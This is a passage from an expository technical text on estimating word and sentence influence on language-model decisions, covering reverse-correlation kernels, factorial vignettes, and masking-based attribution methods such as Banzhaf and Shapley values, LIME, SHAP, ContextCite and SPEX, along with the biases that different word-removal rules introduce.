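Suppose a model always counts correctly and always answers with a score of +8 or −8. The regression gives every letter a weight of 2 in the baseline condition, where the codes add up to +4 or −4, but a weight of 1 in the condition where they add up to +8 or −8. The kernel is half as high in the second condition even though the model's counting and confidence are the same.

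Classification images of human observers likewise give only relative weights. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, analysed an observer that adds up evidence until the total reaches a bound B and then responds at once. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², they proved that the kernel K at time t is

K(t) = (2σ² / B) · w(t)

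where w(t) is the true weight. A more cautious observer, with a higher bound, has a lower kernel even if it weights the evidence identically. Xue and colleagues therefore rest their comparison on the kernel's shape, which tells how influence is distributed over the sequence. They did not rescale the scores when averaging over models, so a model with a wide range of scores also counts for more in the average kernel.

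### Why a flat kernel does not reveal a counter

Even the shape leaves open how the model reached its answer. Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a leaky accumulator, a running total that decays over time. If incoming evidence has weight w(t) and the total decays with time constant τ, evidence from time t contributes to the final total at time T in proportion to

w(t) · exp(−(T − t)/τ)

The kernel measures this product and cannot separate its two factors. Suppose one observer treats four letters equally but halves its running total before adding each new letter. The letters end up with weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. A second observer that forgets nothing but pays more attention to later letters, in those same proportions, has an identical kernel.

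An observer that decides early creates a similar problem. Okazawa and colleagues showed that if people settle on an answer before the stimulus ends, the kernel declines over time even when they give equal weight to all the evidence they use.

A flat kernel is ambiguous too. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making*, simulated three observers. One added up all the evidence, one waited for a single extreme sample and one looked at a single random moment. All three produced practically indistinguishable flat kernels. The third observer's kernel was flat because a random moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, later favoured real integration, based on data from people,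 monkeys and rats, but they needed more evidence than the shape of a kernel.

This objection applies less to the letter task. The simulated observers that ignored most of the evidence could match the accuracy of the one that used it all because the researchers let them perceive each sample more clearly, but a printed letter can't be made clearer. A model that answered according to one random letter would be right only 55 percent of the time in the baseline condition, so higher accuracy combined with a flat kernel is good evidence that the answer depends on many letters.

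A kernel still doesn't show how the model combines the items. If a model is always right and equally confident, its kernel is necessarily flat, whether the model keeps a running count or recounts at the end. The reasoning text is more informative. In most of the trials that Xue and colleagues inspected, the model went back through the letters and wrote down intermediate counts before answering. The researchers suggest that reasoning builds a count that is missing when the model answers directly. But they did not look for a running count in the models' internal states, so they could not rule out that one already exists and reasoning only makes it easier to use.

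### Switching facts on and off

Letters are easy to control because they have no meaning, but they are far removed from a loan application. A second design keeps this control but uses ordinary sentences. As in the hotel experiment, the experimenter varies several facts independently, here within a short description called a vignette. If she uses every combination equally often (a full factorial design), the facts are uncorrelated and she can estimate each fact's effect by subtracting averages.

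Language models suit this design because they can judge every version. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares models with human respondents. The models rated every possible vignette, while the people may have rated only a carefully chosen sample. A model can also judge the same case with and without a fact, with no memory of the other version.

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) used this approach at the Bank of England in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to answer the bank's survey of public attitudes to inflation. Each prompt described a person modelled on a real respondent, with an age, income, region and type of housing, and then gave recent price rises for food, restaurants, energy and everything else. The model chose from a list of ranges for how much prices had changed over the past year. The researchers shuffled the list for each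 respondent because language models can be sensitive to the order of options.

The main scenario used figures from early 2023, when food inflation was 17 percent and energy inflation 88 percent. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before this surge. The researchers treated food and restaurants as one fact, which left three facts that could each take either their 2023 value or a neutral reference value, giving eight versions of the price information for each persona.

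They estimated each fact's effect in two ways. The simpler was to raise one fact's value and leave the others at their reference values. The other was to calculate the fact's Shapley value, which averages its effect over all combinations of the other facts. The table also compares the model's sensitivity to each price with that item's share of household spending, which is roughly how much the price should affect overall inflation.

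| | Food and restaurants | Energy | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Change in answer per point of inflation | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Effect when raised alone (points) | 7.04 | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Shapley value (points) | 6.18 | 2.79 | 1.76 |

The model responded to food prices about four times as strongly as their share of spending would justify, and to energy prices about three and a half times as strongly. People also overreact to food prices, so the model's error resembles human judgement in this respect. But the model's answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with those of the individuals it was imitating when the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, was set to zero.

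Raising energy prices had a much larger effect when food prices were also high (last row) than when energy was raised alone. An experiment that changed one fact at a time would have missed this interaction. Raising only food and energy brought the answer to about 11.1 percent, close to the 11.8 percent in the full scenario, even though "everything else" makes up four-fifths of spending.

The effects also depend on the values the experimenter chooses. The model barely responded to inflation in "everything else" between zero and 2 percent, then responded almost in proportion above that. For food, its answers stopped rising steadily at levels as high as those of 2023. Testing two values measures only the difference between them, so testing just zero and 2 percent would have suggested that the model ignores most of the economy. Anesti and colleagues concluded that the language model has no fully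 consistent model of consumer prices. Most of their results come from a single model that is now old, and they advise checking again whenever the model or the setting changes.

### The price of control

Varying items independently lets researchers separate their effects, but it also produces cases that rarely or never occur. Real energy and food prices tend to rise together, and surgeons seldom apply for loans with a waiter's income. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) builds freelancer profiles from every combination of attributes, which breaks the correlations found in real profiles and isolates the effect of each attribute. It acknowledges that the resulting dataset does not represent the actual market.

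Some facts are also hard to separate because the same words express them. In one of the German vignettes in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, the noun phrase that gives a person's religion also reveals their gender. The experimenter can vary religion and gender independently, but couldn't attribute a weight on those words to only one of them.

Letter sequences are further still from ordinary prose. A letter contributes the same amount wherever it stands, so a larger weight at the end is clearly a bias. In a loan application, by contrast, the last sentence may deserve extra weight because it mentions a bankruptcy, and "never" contributes nothing until it has a verb to modify. Xue and colleagues warn that even for letters, the kernel might look different if the whole sequence arrived in one prompt instead of one letter per turn. They also tested only fairly small models, which use at most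 12 billion parameters per token, and left open whether the largest models have the same trouble with direct answers.

The recency effect in the letter task is therefore reason to check whether a model reading a loan application neglects the middle paragraphs, but not reason enough to assume that it does. One way to check is to move the same paragraph to different places in real applications. To find out which words mattered in one particular application, the experimenter has to start from that text and accept less control over what varies.

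## Turning responses to masked texts into weights

The usual way to start from an existing text is to hide random sets of its words, one set per trial, and fit a simple model to the responses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a mask pattern. In the simplest scheme every word survives independently of the others, with the same keep probability p.
2. Build the masked text, for instance by deleting the hidden words, and send it to the language model.
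3. Record the decision score.
4. After some hundreds or thousands of trials, fit a surrogate model that predicts the score from the mask pattern.

Most methods use a linear surrogate:

f(z) ≈ c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here d is the number of words, zᵢ is 1 if word i was kept and 0 if it was masked, and the experimenter chooses the c and weights that minimize the squared prediction errors. The weight for "nurse" in a loan application is its fitted w.

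### Why a weight is a difference between two averages

If the words survive independently, each weight has a simple meaning. The zs are then uncorrelated, and the least-squares weight for a word is the covariance between its z and the score, divided by the variance of its z. The variance is p(1 − p). The covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between the average score with the word and the average score without it. The common factor cancels, which leaves

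wᵢ = average score when word i survives − average score when word i is hidden

This argument applies regardless of how the language model works. In an additive model such as the bag-of-words observer, each word has one fixed effect, and the difference equals that effect. For any other model, the difference is the word's average effect over the particular masked texts that the experimenter generated.

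*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives the general form of this result. The paper is in cooperative game theory, which studies how much each player contributes to what a group achieves. Here the players are words, the unmasked words form a coalition, and the score is what the coalition earns. Marichal and Mathonet call the coefficient the weighted Banzhaf index, and with p = 1/2 it is the ordinary Banzhaf value.

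The averages and the regression agree exactly only with unlimited trials. In 300 trials, "nurse" might by chance be kept slightly more often when "bankruptcy" is kept too, and the simple difference for "nurse" would then include some of the effect of "bankruptcy". Regression corrects for this overlap, but an ordinary regression on a 200-word text needs at least 201 trials to have a unique solution. The averages can be calculated from any number of trials.

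### The weight of "good" in "not good"

The dependence on the other words is easiest to see in a text of two words. Suppose a model that rates reviews gives these scores:

| Surviving text | Score |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not | −0.5 |
| not good | −2 |

If "not" is hidden, "good" raises the score by 2. If "not" is present, "good" lowers it from −0.5 to −2, a change of −1.5. Since "not" is present with probability p, the weight of "good" is

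2(1 − p) − 1.5p = 2 − 3.5p

The −3.5 is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of "good" changes when "not" is present. The same reasoning gives "not" a weight of −0.5 − 3.5p.

| Calculation | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Keep probability 0.1 | +1.65 | −0.85 |
| Keep probability 0.5 (Banzhaf value) | +0.25 | −2.25 |
| Keep probability 0.9 | −1.15 | −3.65 |
| Remove only this word | −1.5 | −4 |
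| Shapley value | +0.25 | −2.25 |

The weight of "good" changes sign at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Two experimenters with the same model, the same text and unlimited trials could therefore correctly report opposite signs if one hid half of the words and the other hid a tenth.

At a keep probability of 0.1, most of the text is gone, and the weight is close to the word's effect on its own. An experimenter could use this weight to find out whether the model treats "good" as a positive word. At 0.9, the text is nearly intact, and the weight is close to the effect of removing that one word. This is the right weight for an applicant who asks whether she should have left a word out. The −1.5 for "good" is correct because the word completes a negative phrase, and the text would have scored higher without it. A keep probability of 0.5 counts every combination of the other words equally, so it gives the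 weights that best predict the response to a randomly chosen combination.

The Shapley value is a way of dividing a total among the parts that produce it. For a word, it is the average change in score when that word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added to an empty text. If "good" comes first, the change is +2, and if it comes after "not", the change is −1.5, so its Shapley value is +0.25. The Shapley values of "good" and "not" add up to −2, the difference in score between the full text and the empty one. The removal effects add up to −5.5 because each includes the whole interaction between the two words. Stating what share of a recommendation came from each sentence requires numbers that add up to the total, as Shapley values do.

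The Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal for two words, but they can differ in longer texts. Suppose a three-word phrase raises the score by 12 only when it is complete, so removing any one word from it lowers the score by 12. Each word's Shapley value is 4, a third of the total. Its Banzhaf value is 3, because the other two words are both present only a quarter of the time. If each word is kept with probability 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12, and the experimenter would probably miss the phrase.

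Marichal and Mathonet relate these quantities by treating the Banzhaf and Shapley values as centres of mass of the whole family of weights. Averaging 2 − 3.5p over all keep probabilities from 0 to 1 gives 0.25, the Shapley value of "good". In general, the averaged effect is the Shapley value if the experimenter draws one random keep probability per trial and uses it for all words, and the Banzhaf value if she draws a separate one for each word.

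Removing one word or sentence at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose an application mentions a bankruptcy in two sentences, either of which is enough to lower the score by 2. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both get a weight of zero. With a keep probability of 0.5, each gets −1. A bank that only removed one sentence at a time could conclude that the model ignores bankruptcies.

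For these reasons, a weight means little unless the experimenter reports the keep probability with it. Repeating part of the experiment with a different keep probability is also a quick check for interactions, since the weights of an additive model would stay the same.

### What is lost when only choices are available

If a service returns no probabilities, the experimenter can record only "approve" or "refuse". Take an observer without internal noise that gives three words weights of 3, 1 and 1 and approves whenever the surviving words add up to at least 2.5. If the heavy word survives, the total is at least 3 and the observer approves. If it doesn't, the total is at most 2 and the observer refuses. The approval rate is therefore 1 with the heavy word and 0 without it, while the other two words make no difference:

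| Recorded response | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same failure occurs with the two-pixel observer under coin-flip noise. Running more trials or changing the keep probability doesn't help, because the two words with smaller weights never change an answer.

Switching from averaging to logistic regression would not help here, because the heavy word predicts every answer perfectly. The fit keeps improving as that word's weight grows towards infinity, and the data contain no information about the other two words.

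Logistic regression does help when the answers are partly random. Suppose the same observer approves with log-odds equal to its total minus 2.5. A language model with two possible answers behaves this way if it samples them in proportion to their probabilities, because the log-odds then equal the decision score. When each word is kept with probability 0.5, keeping the heavy word raises the approval rate by 59 percentage points and keeping a light word raises it by 15, a ratio of about 3.9 to 1. This exaggerates the true ratio of 3 to 1 because the approval rate flattens out near 0 and 1. Logistic regression accounts for the flattening and recovers the true ratio given enough trials. If a service always returns the most probable answer, the randomness is gone and the lighter words may show no effect.

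Simulations in vision science gave a more favourable result. *Estimating classification images with generalized linear and additive models* (Knoblauch and Maloney, 2008) compared the usual linear analysis with a generalized linear model, a type that includes logistic regression. The generalized linear model recovered the template more accurately when the observer had no internal noise, and its advantage shrank as internal noise increased. The result probably differs from the one for masked words because the noise added to pictures is finely graded. Some noisy pictures fall so close to the observer's criterion that even a small weight changes the answer, but a handful of words that are either present or absent may never produce a text that close.

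An experimenter can sometimes move the decision closer to the criterion. If she adds a mildly unfavourable sentence that lowers every total by 1, the observer approves only when the heavy word survives with at least one of the others. The differences in approval rate become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, which happen to be in exactly the same ratio as the words' weights. *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues* kept its three listeners near the criterion in a similar way while they tried to tell "aba" from "ada" in noise. A computer adjusted the loudness of the speech so that they were right about 75 percent of the time. With a language model, the added sentence may do more than shift the total, so an experimenter should try several sentences.

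Estimating weights from choices can require many trials. In the listening experiment, each listener gave 10,000 answers, from which the researchers had to estimate 1,380 weights, one for each small region of time and frequency. Even with that many answers, they considered a plain logistic fit too noisy to read, so they added a penalty that favoured smooth maps, in which neighbouring regions have similar weights. Smoothness makes little sense for text, where neighbouring words such as "not" and "the" can differ greatly in importance. Methods for language models mostly assume instead that only a few parts of the text matter.

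### LIME, SHAP and ContextCite

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, made this procedure popular in machine learning. It does not hide words independently. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the text version draws a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, removes that many words at random, and by default repeats this 5,000 times. In the regression, each masked text then counts with weight

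exp(−(1 − √t)² / 2ν²)

where t is the fraction of words that survived and ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A text that keeps nine-tenths of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half has 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has 0.02. LIME therefore pays most attention to texts that resemble the original.

The bandwidth, like the keep probability, can change the sign of a result. In one of their examples, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative weight at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and thought the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Applying their formulas to "not good" in a long review whose other words have no effect gives "good" a weight of about −0.2 at the default bandwidth and +0.25 at a very large one. For pairs of words in long texts, the default is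 roughly equivalent to a keep probability of 0.63, just past the point where the sign changes. A user who sees "good" highlighted as a negative word can't tell from the display that the sign depends on the bandwidth.

Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear surrogate but weights the masked texts so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A mask that keeps k of d words has weight

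(d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The fit must also match the scores of the full text and the empty text exactly. For a ten-word text, a mask that keeps one or nine words has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The extremes count so heavily because the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every number of surviving words, and there are only ten ways to keep one word but 252 ways to keep five. Exact calculation is out of reach for most texts, since 20 words already have 1,048,576 mask patterns, so Kernel SHAP works from a sample.

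Estimators of the Banzhaf value can be simpler. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach, maximum sample reuse, that uses every response in the estimate for every word. If each word is kept with probability 0.5, the estimate for a word is the average response when it is kept minus the average response when it is masked. The classification image is based on the same idea.

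In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) moved the approach from classifiers to text generation, asking which sentences of a document led a language model to produce a particular statement. They removed sentences at random, keeping each one independently with probability 0.5, so every set of sentences was equally likely. Each time, they measured the probability p_R that the model would still produce its original response. They used log(p_R / (1 − p_R)) as the score because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which a probability cannot take. With only two possible answers, this score is the decision score.

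The main difference from LIME is in the penalty. ContextCite uses the LASSO, which minimises

Σ (score − predicted score)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The LASSO suits a response that depends on only a few sentences because it sets many weights to exactly zero, whereas a ridge penalty only shrinks them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two, and the number of relevant sentences was often small even in long documents. If most of the weights are zero, the experimenter needs far fewer trials than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 masked versions were enough for a document of 98 sentences. Two sentences produced most of the effect, and removing both changed the score by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate described the model well.

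The drawback of this saving is that the LASSO may set small or spread-out effects to zero. In the two-word example, a strong enough penalty would keep "not" and drop "good". ContextCite also needs the probability of a given response, which many commercial services don't provide. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) proposes an alternative for that situation based on bandit algorithms, which use earlier results to choose the remaining queries.

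Other researchers removed one piece at a time, a method usually called leave-one-out. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a sentence's score as the log-probability of the original response with the full text minus its log-probability without that sentence. A text with 98 sentences needs 99 runs of the model. They made this over 300 times faster by reusing calculations for the unchanged beginning of the text, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a small model from the same family in place of the large one. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, which suggests that redundant sentences within a paragraph were uncommon in their question-answering data. A user of a closed commercial model can test paragraphs first, but the other two techniques require a model she can run herself.

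### Finding interactions

Linear weights cannot show what rule a model follows. Mardaoui and Garreau analysed a classifier that outputs yes if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They proved that LIME gives large weights to the words a simple rule like this depends on and small weights to the rest. With a keep probability of 0.5, "food" gets a weight of 0.75 and the other two words get 0.25 each. But a classifier that requires "food" together with at least one of the other two words gets exactly the same weights, even though the two classifiers give different outputs for a review that contains "food" and neither of the other words. Only the surrogate's constant differs. It is 0 for the first classifier and −0.25 for the second, because the second returns yes less often.

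Adding products such as z₁z₂ to the regression, each with its own weight, would account for interactions between words, but this quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer. A 200-word application has 19,900 pairs of words and 1,313,400 triples. Methods that listed every combination could handle only about 20 words.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoided the list by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They write the score as a Fourier series, a sum of terms that each switch between plus and minus as words are hidden. If x is +1 for a surviving word and −1 for a hidden one, the scores for "not good" are

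f = −0.125 + 0.125·x_good − 1.125·x_not − 0.875·x_good·x_not

The coefficient of a single word is half its weight at a keep probability of 0.5. The last term is the interaction. This formula reproduces all four scores exactly. A text with n words has 2ⁿ possible terms, and nearly all of them are close to zero if the assumption holds.

SPEX finds the large terms by using structured masks that sort the terms into groups. The experimenter can calculate only the sum of each group, but when there are few large terms, many groups contain just one of them. SPEX then repeats the queries with a fixed set of words flipped between hidden and visible, which reverses a term's sign if an odd number of its words are in that set. After several such flips, the pattern of signs identifies the words in the term. The many small terms make some signs wrong, so Kang and colleagues took the flips from an error-correcting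 code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message after some of its bits have been corrupted. After identifying a term, the algorithm subtracts it from the groups that contained it and examines those groups again.

This works for about 1,000 words or sentences. Kang and colleagues measured how well each surrogate predicted the scores of 10,000 new masked versions of a text, and SPEX did up to 20 percent better than methods that give each word one weight. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", those methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive weights, while SPEX identified the pair as a double negative.

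They also tried SPEX on a reasoning error. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, read a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative weights to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" plus "pulling" and "lever". The researchers read this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the famous version of the problem. That is plausible, and the four-word combination is certainly more informative than "trolley" alone, but the interaction shows only which words acted together.

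SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for a text with 100 words or sentences. The number grows with the logarithm of the length, so a text with 1,000 needs only about 30,000, but either number takes a lot of compute with a large model. The method can fail completely if the model's response depends on many interactions of similar size.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of model calls needed by a factor of about ten. It exploits the fact that when a set of words has a large interaction term, smaller sets of the same words usually have large terms too. For the largest terms in 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, consistently more than 80 percent of the sets one word smaller were also among the largest. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, learn such patterns well because a tree can split on one important word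 and then on others that matter within each branch.

ProxySPEX therefore uses ordinary random masks with every pattern equally likely, fits the trees to the scores and reads the Fourier terms off the trees. About 200 terms kept nearly all of the accuracy. ProxySPEX's predictions were on average about 15 to 25 percent better than those of a LASSO fitted to the same number of responses. As the number of trials grew, ProxySPEX kept improving but the LASSO stopped, presumably because it could not represent the interactions. With these smaller numbers of trials, the original SPEX often did worse than the LASSO.

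The trees could still miss an interaction between words that have no average effect individually, since a tree would have no basis for splitting on the first of them. "Not good" is easier to detect because "not" has a large term, even though the term for "good" is small. A tree would probably split on "not" and then find that "good" has a different effect in each branch.

Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because it predicted responses to masked texts worse than guessing the average every time. But the test favored the LASSO. About half of the words in the test texts were masked, and the LASSO fits its weights to such texts, whereas Shapley values split the difference between the model's responses to a full text and an empty one among the words.

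### Methods in current use

LIME and Kernel SHAP now serve largely as baselines for newer methods, but the quantities behind them are still in use. ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, separates fitting the responses from choosing which quantity to report. It fits trees as ProxySPEX does, then calculates Shapley values, Banzhaf values or their interactions exactly from the trees. Because the trees never match the language model perfectly, ProxySHAP can also estimate the same quantity for their prediction errors and add it as a correction. Across 54 datasets of text, images, tables and other material, its error was lower than that of ProxySPEX when there were few queries. When there were many, its error was lower than that of KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions.

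The correction reliably improves the weights of single words. For interactions between words, it can add more noise than it removes, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. In medium-sized problems, it helped only with more than 10,000 queries. For a loan application of 200 words, an experimenter would usually do better to report the uncorrected interactions from the trees and accept some bias.

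Sparse linear surrogates still need relatively few model runs. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces how earlier parts of a conversation influence what an AI agent does later, uses ContextCite as one of its scoring methods, with 64 model runs per statement. The settings that Butler and colleagues tested would need about 3,000 to 12,000 runs for a 200-word text. Researchers are also still studying leave-one-out, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) examines how few calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out values at once. When a service returns only text, the interpreter in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* needs no new queries for each explanation, but it must first be trained on many responses from the same model.

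An experimenter can choose between a linear surrogate and trees after collecting data, because ContextCite and ProxySPEX draw their masks in the same way. She can fit both to the same responses and compare their predictions for masked texts not used in fitting. If the trees predict no better, the linear weights are probably an adequate summary at that keep probability. If the trees predict much better, some words are acting together, and a single weight for "good" would not show how its effect changes when "not" is present.

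## Deleting and masking words

A mask pattern specifies which words to hide, but not how to hide them. The experimenter can delete a word, replace it with a symbol or, if she runs the model herself, leave the text unchanged and block the word's information from reaching the rest of the network. Two experiments that use the same mask patterns but hide words differently can give different weights.

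### What each removal rule does to the input

Deletion is the simplest rule and the one LIME uses. Deleting "never" from "has never missed a payment" leaves "has missed a payment", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deletion also moves every later word one position earlier, and because a language model's output depends on word position, the shift alone may change the score slightly.

Deletion can also change how the remaining text splits into tokens. Many models have one token for a word at the start of a text and another for the same word after a space, so deleting the first word can change the token for the second. Removing tokens instead of whole words makes the problem worse. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains a language model's predictions from tables written as text, gives the example of deleting the "5" in "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0". Its method deletes the whole entry,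 both label and number.

Overwriting single characters can also change how a model splits its input into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines a test for DNA models that replaces one letter of the sequence at a time with an N. HyenaDNA reads letter by letter, so the test measures its response to the missing letters. DNABERT-2 groups frequent letter sequences into longer tokens, which an N can break up. After 20 to 50 replacements, its input had 1.28 to 1.67 times as many tokens, so the test also measured the effect of the new splits. Blanking out letters inside English words would cause the same problem.

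A placeholder marks where a word was removed. Some models have a special token for this purpose. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was trained to predict the words hidden by its mask token. Most chat models were trained to predict the next token instead and have no mask token, so an experimenter who types [MASK] is sending a few ordinary tokens. These may have appeared in programming tutorials in the model's training data, but training gave them no fixed meaning as a sign for a missing word. The model might treat them as a redaction or as a blank in an incomplete form, and it could sensibly refuse a loan because the form is incomplete.

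The other two rules require access to the model's internals. One replaces the word's embedding with zeros. The other changes attention, the mechanism through which a model combines information from different tokens. It sets the attention that goes to the hidden token to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. A related method, AtMan, alters the attention weights and measures how the output changes. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted AtMan to Llama 3.1-8B, a model with public weights.

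| Removal rule | What the model receives | Possible with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text, with later words moved forward | Yes |
| Typed placeholder | Ordinary characters in the gap | Yes |
| Special token | A vocabulary entry that stands for no word | Rarely |
| Zeroed embedding | A list of zeros in the word's position | No |
| Blocked attention | The other words in their old positions | No |

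### How damage gets into the weights

Hiding a word removes its information and also damages the text, so the measured change in score includes the model's response to both. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) warns that leaving words out of a prompt often disrupts its grammar and makes the output erratic. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many programs replace the word with a fixed token to keep the length of the text stable.

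The damage generally grows with the amount of missing text. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report a strong correlation between the size of the distortion and the fraction of the input removed. For an additive observer, the damage can be written as a penalty g(m) that depends on the number m of hidden words:

f(z) = c + Σ βᵢzᵢ − g(m)

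The weight for word i, which is the average score with the word minus the average without it, then becomes

wᵢ = βᵢ + average of [g(k + 1) − g(k)]

where k counts the hidden words other than word i. Each weight thus includes the extra damage from hiding one more word.

Suppose an application contains the sentence "The applicant has steady work and old debts", and the true weights are those in the first column of numbers below. If hiding any word lowers the score by an extra 0.3, all the estimated weights rise by 0.3. Now suppose instead that hiding a word lowers the score by an extra 0.6, but only if it breaks the grammar. Hiding "steady" leaves a grammatical sentence, "The applicant has work and old debts", but hiding "has" leaves "The applicant steady work and old debts", which is ungrammatical.

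| Word | True weight | Penalty of 0.3 for every word | Penalty of 0.6 for broken grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| old | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| has | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| debts | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The constant penalty preserves the order of the words but makes "debts" seem to count only slightly against approval. The uneven penalty ranks "has" first and gives "debts" the wrong sign. If the damage made approval more likely instead, all the weights would move down.

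More trials would not help, and neither would adding the number of hidden words to the regression. The mask pattern already determines that number, so an observer with a constant penalty gives the same scores as an undamaged observer with larger weights and a different constant c. The experimenter needs outside information, such as a word she knows has no effect. If she knew that the true weight of "has" was zero, she could subtract 0.3 from every weight in the second column and recover the true weights. With the uneven penalty, subtracting 0.6 from every weight would give "steady" a weight of −0.1.

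The number of words hidden at once also affects the results. Some models might react to whether a text is damaged but hardly to how badly. If an experimenter removes one word at a time from such a model's input, every word's weight includes the full penalty for damage, because only the original text is intact. If she hides half of a 200-word text at random, practically every version is damaged, so the penalty becomes part of the constant term instead of the words' weights. But with so many words hidden, the model may process the remaining ones differently than it would in a whole text, just as people in the bubbles experiment changed their strategy when they saw only fragments.

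### Comparing removal rules on BERT

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) measured the damage from different removal rules. The researchers trained ten copies each of BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on each of two tasks. In SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every rule removed the same tokens, so lower accuracy under one rule suggests that it did more damage.

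BERT's mask token and blocked attention did best. The better of the two beat the next-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa on SNLI, and the largest margins on SST-2 fell between these. On SST-2, zeroed embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention for RoBERTa. A fifth rule, which averaged the model's predictions over plausible replacement words, was often more than 10 points below the best. That comparison may be unfair, because the researchers used a single random mask for this rule but took a majority vote over ten for the others. The two best rules may also have done better than deletion partly because they preserve the positions of the gaps, which gives the model extra information.

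In a second round, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text to the training data. Each copy kept the original label but only 5 to 50 percent of the tokens. For BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the rules. It lowered accuracy on intact texts by about 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Much of the original accuracy loss therefore seems to have come from unfamiliar input, though the extra training may also have made the models better at predicting labels from fragments.

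The same training made the words appear less important. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing those words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 in the retrained ones.

One could argue that none of this is an error, because if removing "has" lowers the score, an accurate description of the model should include that. Hase and colleagues accept this for any single trained model, since only the change to the text can have caused the change in the prediction. But they object that the model's response to an unfamiliar input is arbitrary. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, and calculates a word's weight as the model's output for the word minus its output for the mask token. The mask token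 never appeared with a label during this training, so the output for it depends largely on accidents such as the network's random starting values. The weight therefore depends on those accidents too, although people who read it expect it to reflect what the model learned.

This seems right for an auditor who wants to know how a bank's model treats the word "nurse" in applications people write. It matters less to someone who wants to know what happens when a scanner drops words. Retraining doesn't help the auditor, because she usually can't retrain a commercial model, and if she could, she would then be explaining a different model from the bank's.

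### Confident answers to nonsense

Removing words from an input does not always lower a model's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word that contributed least to a model's prediction, stopping when any further removal would have changed the answer. They did this for questions about a passage, questions about a picture, and the second sentence of each SNLI pair. This reduced one question about a passage on Nikola Tesla, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

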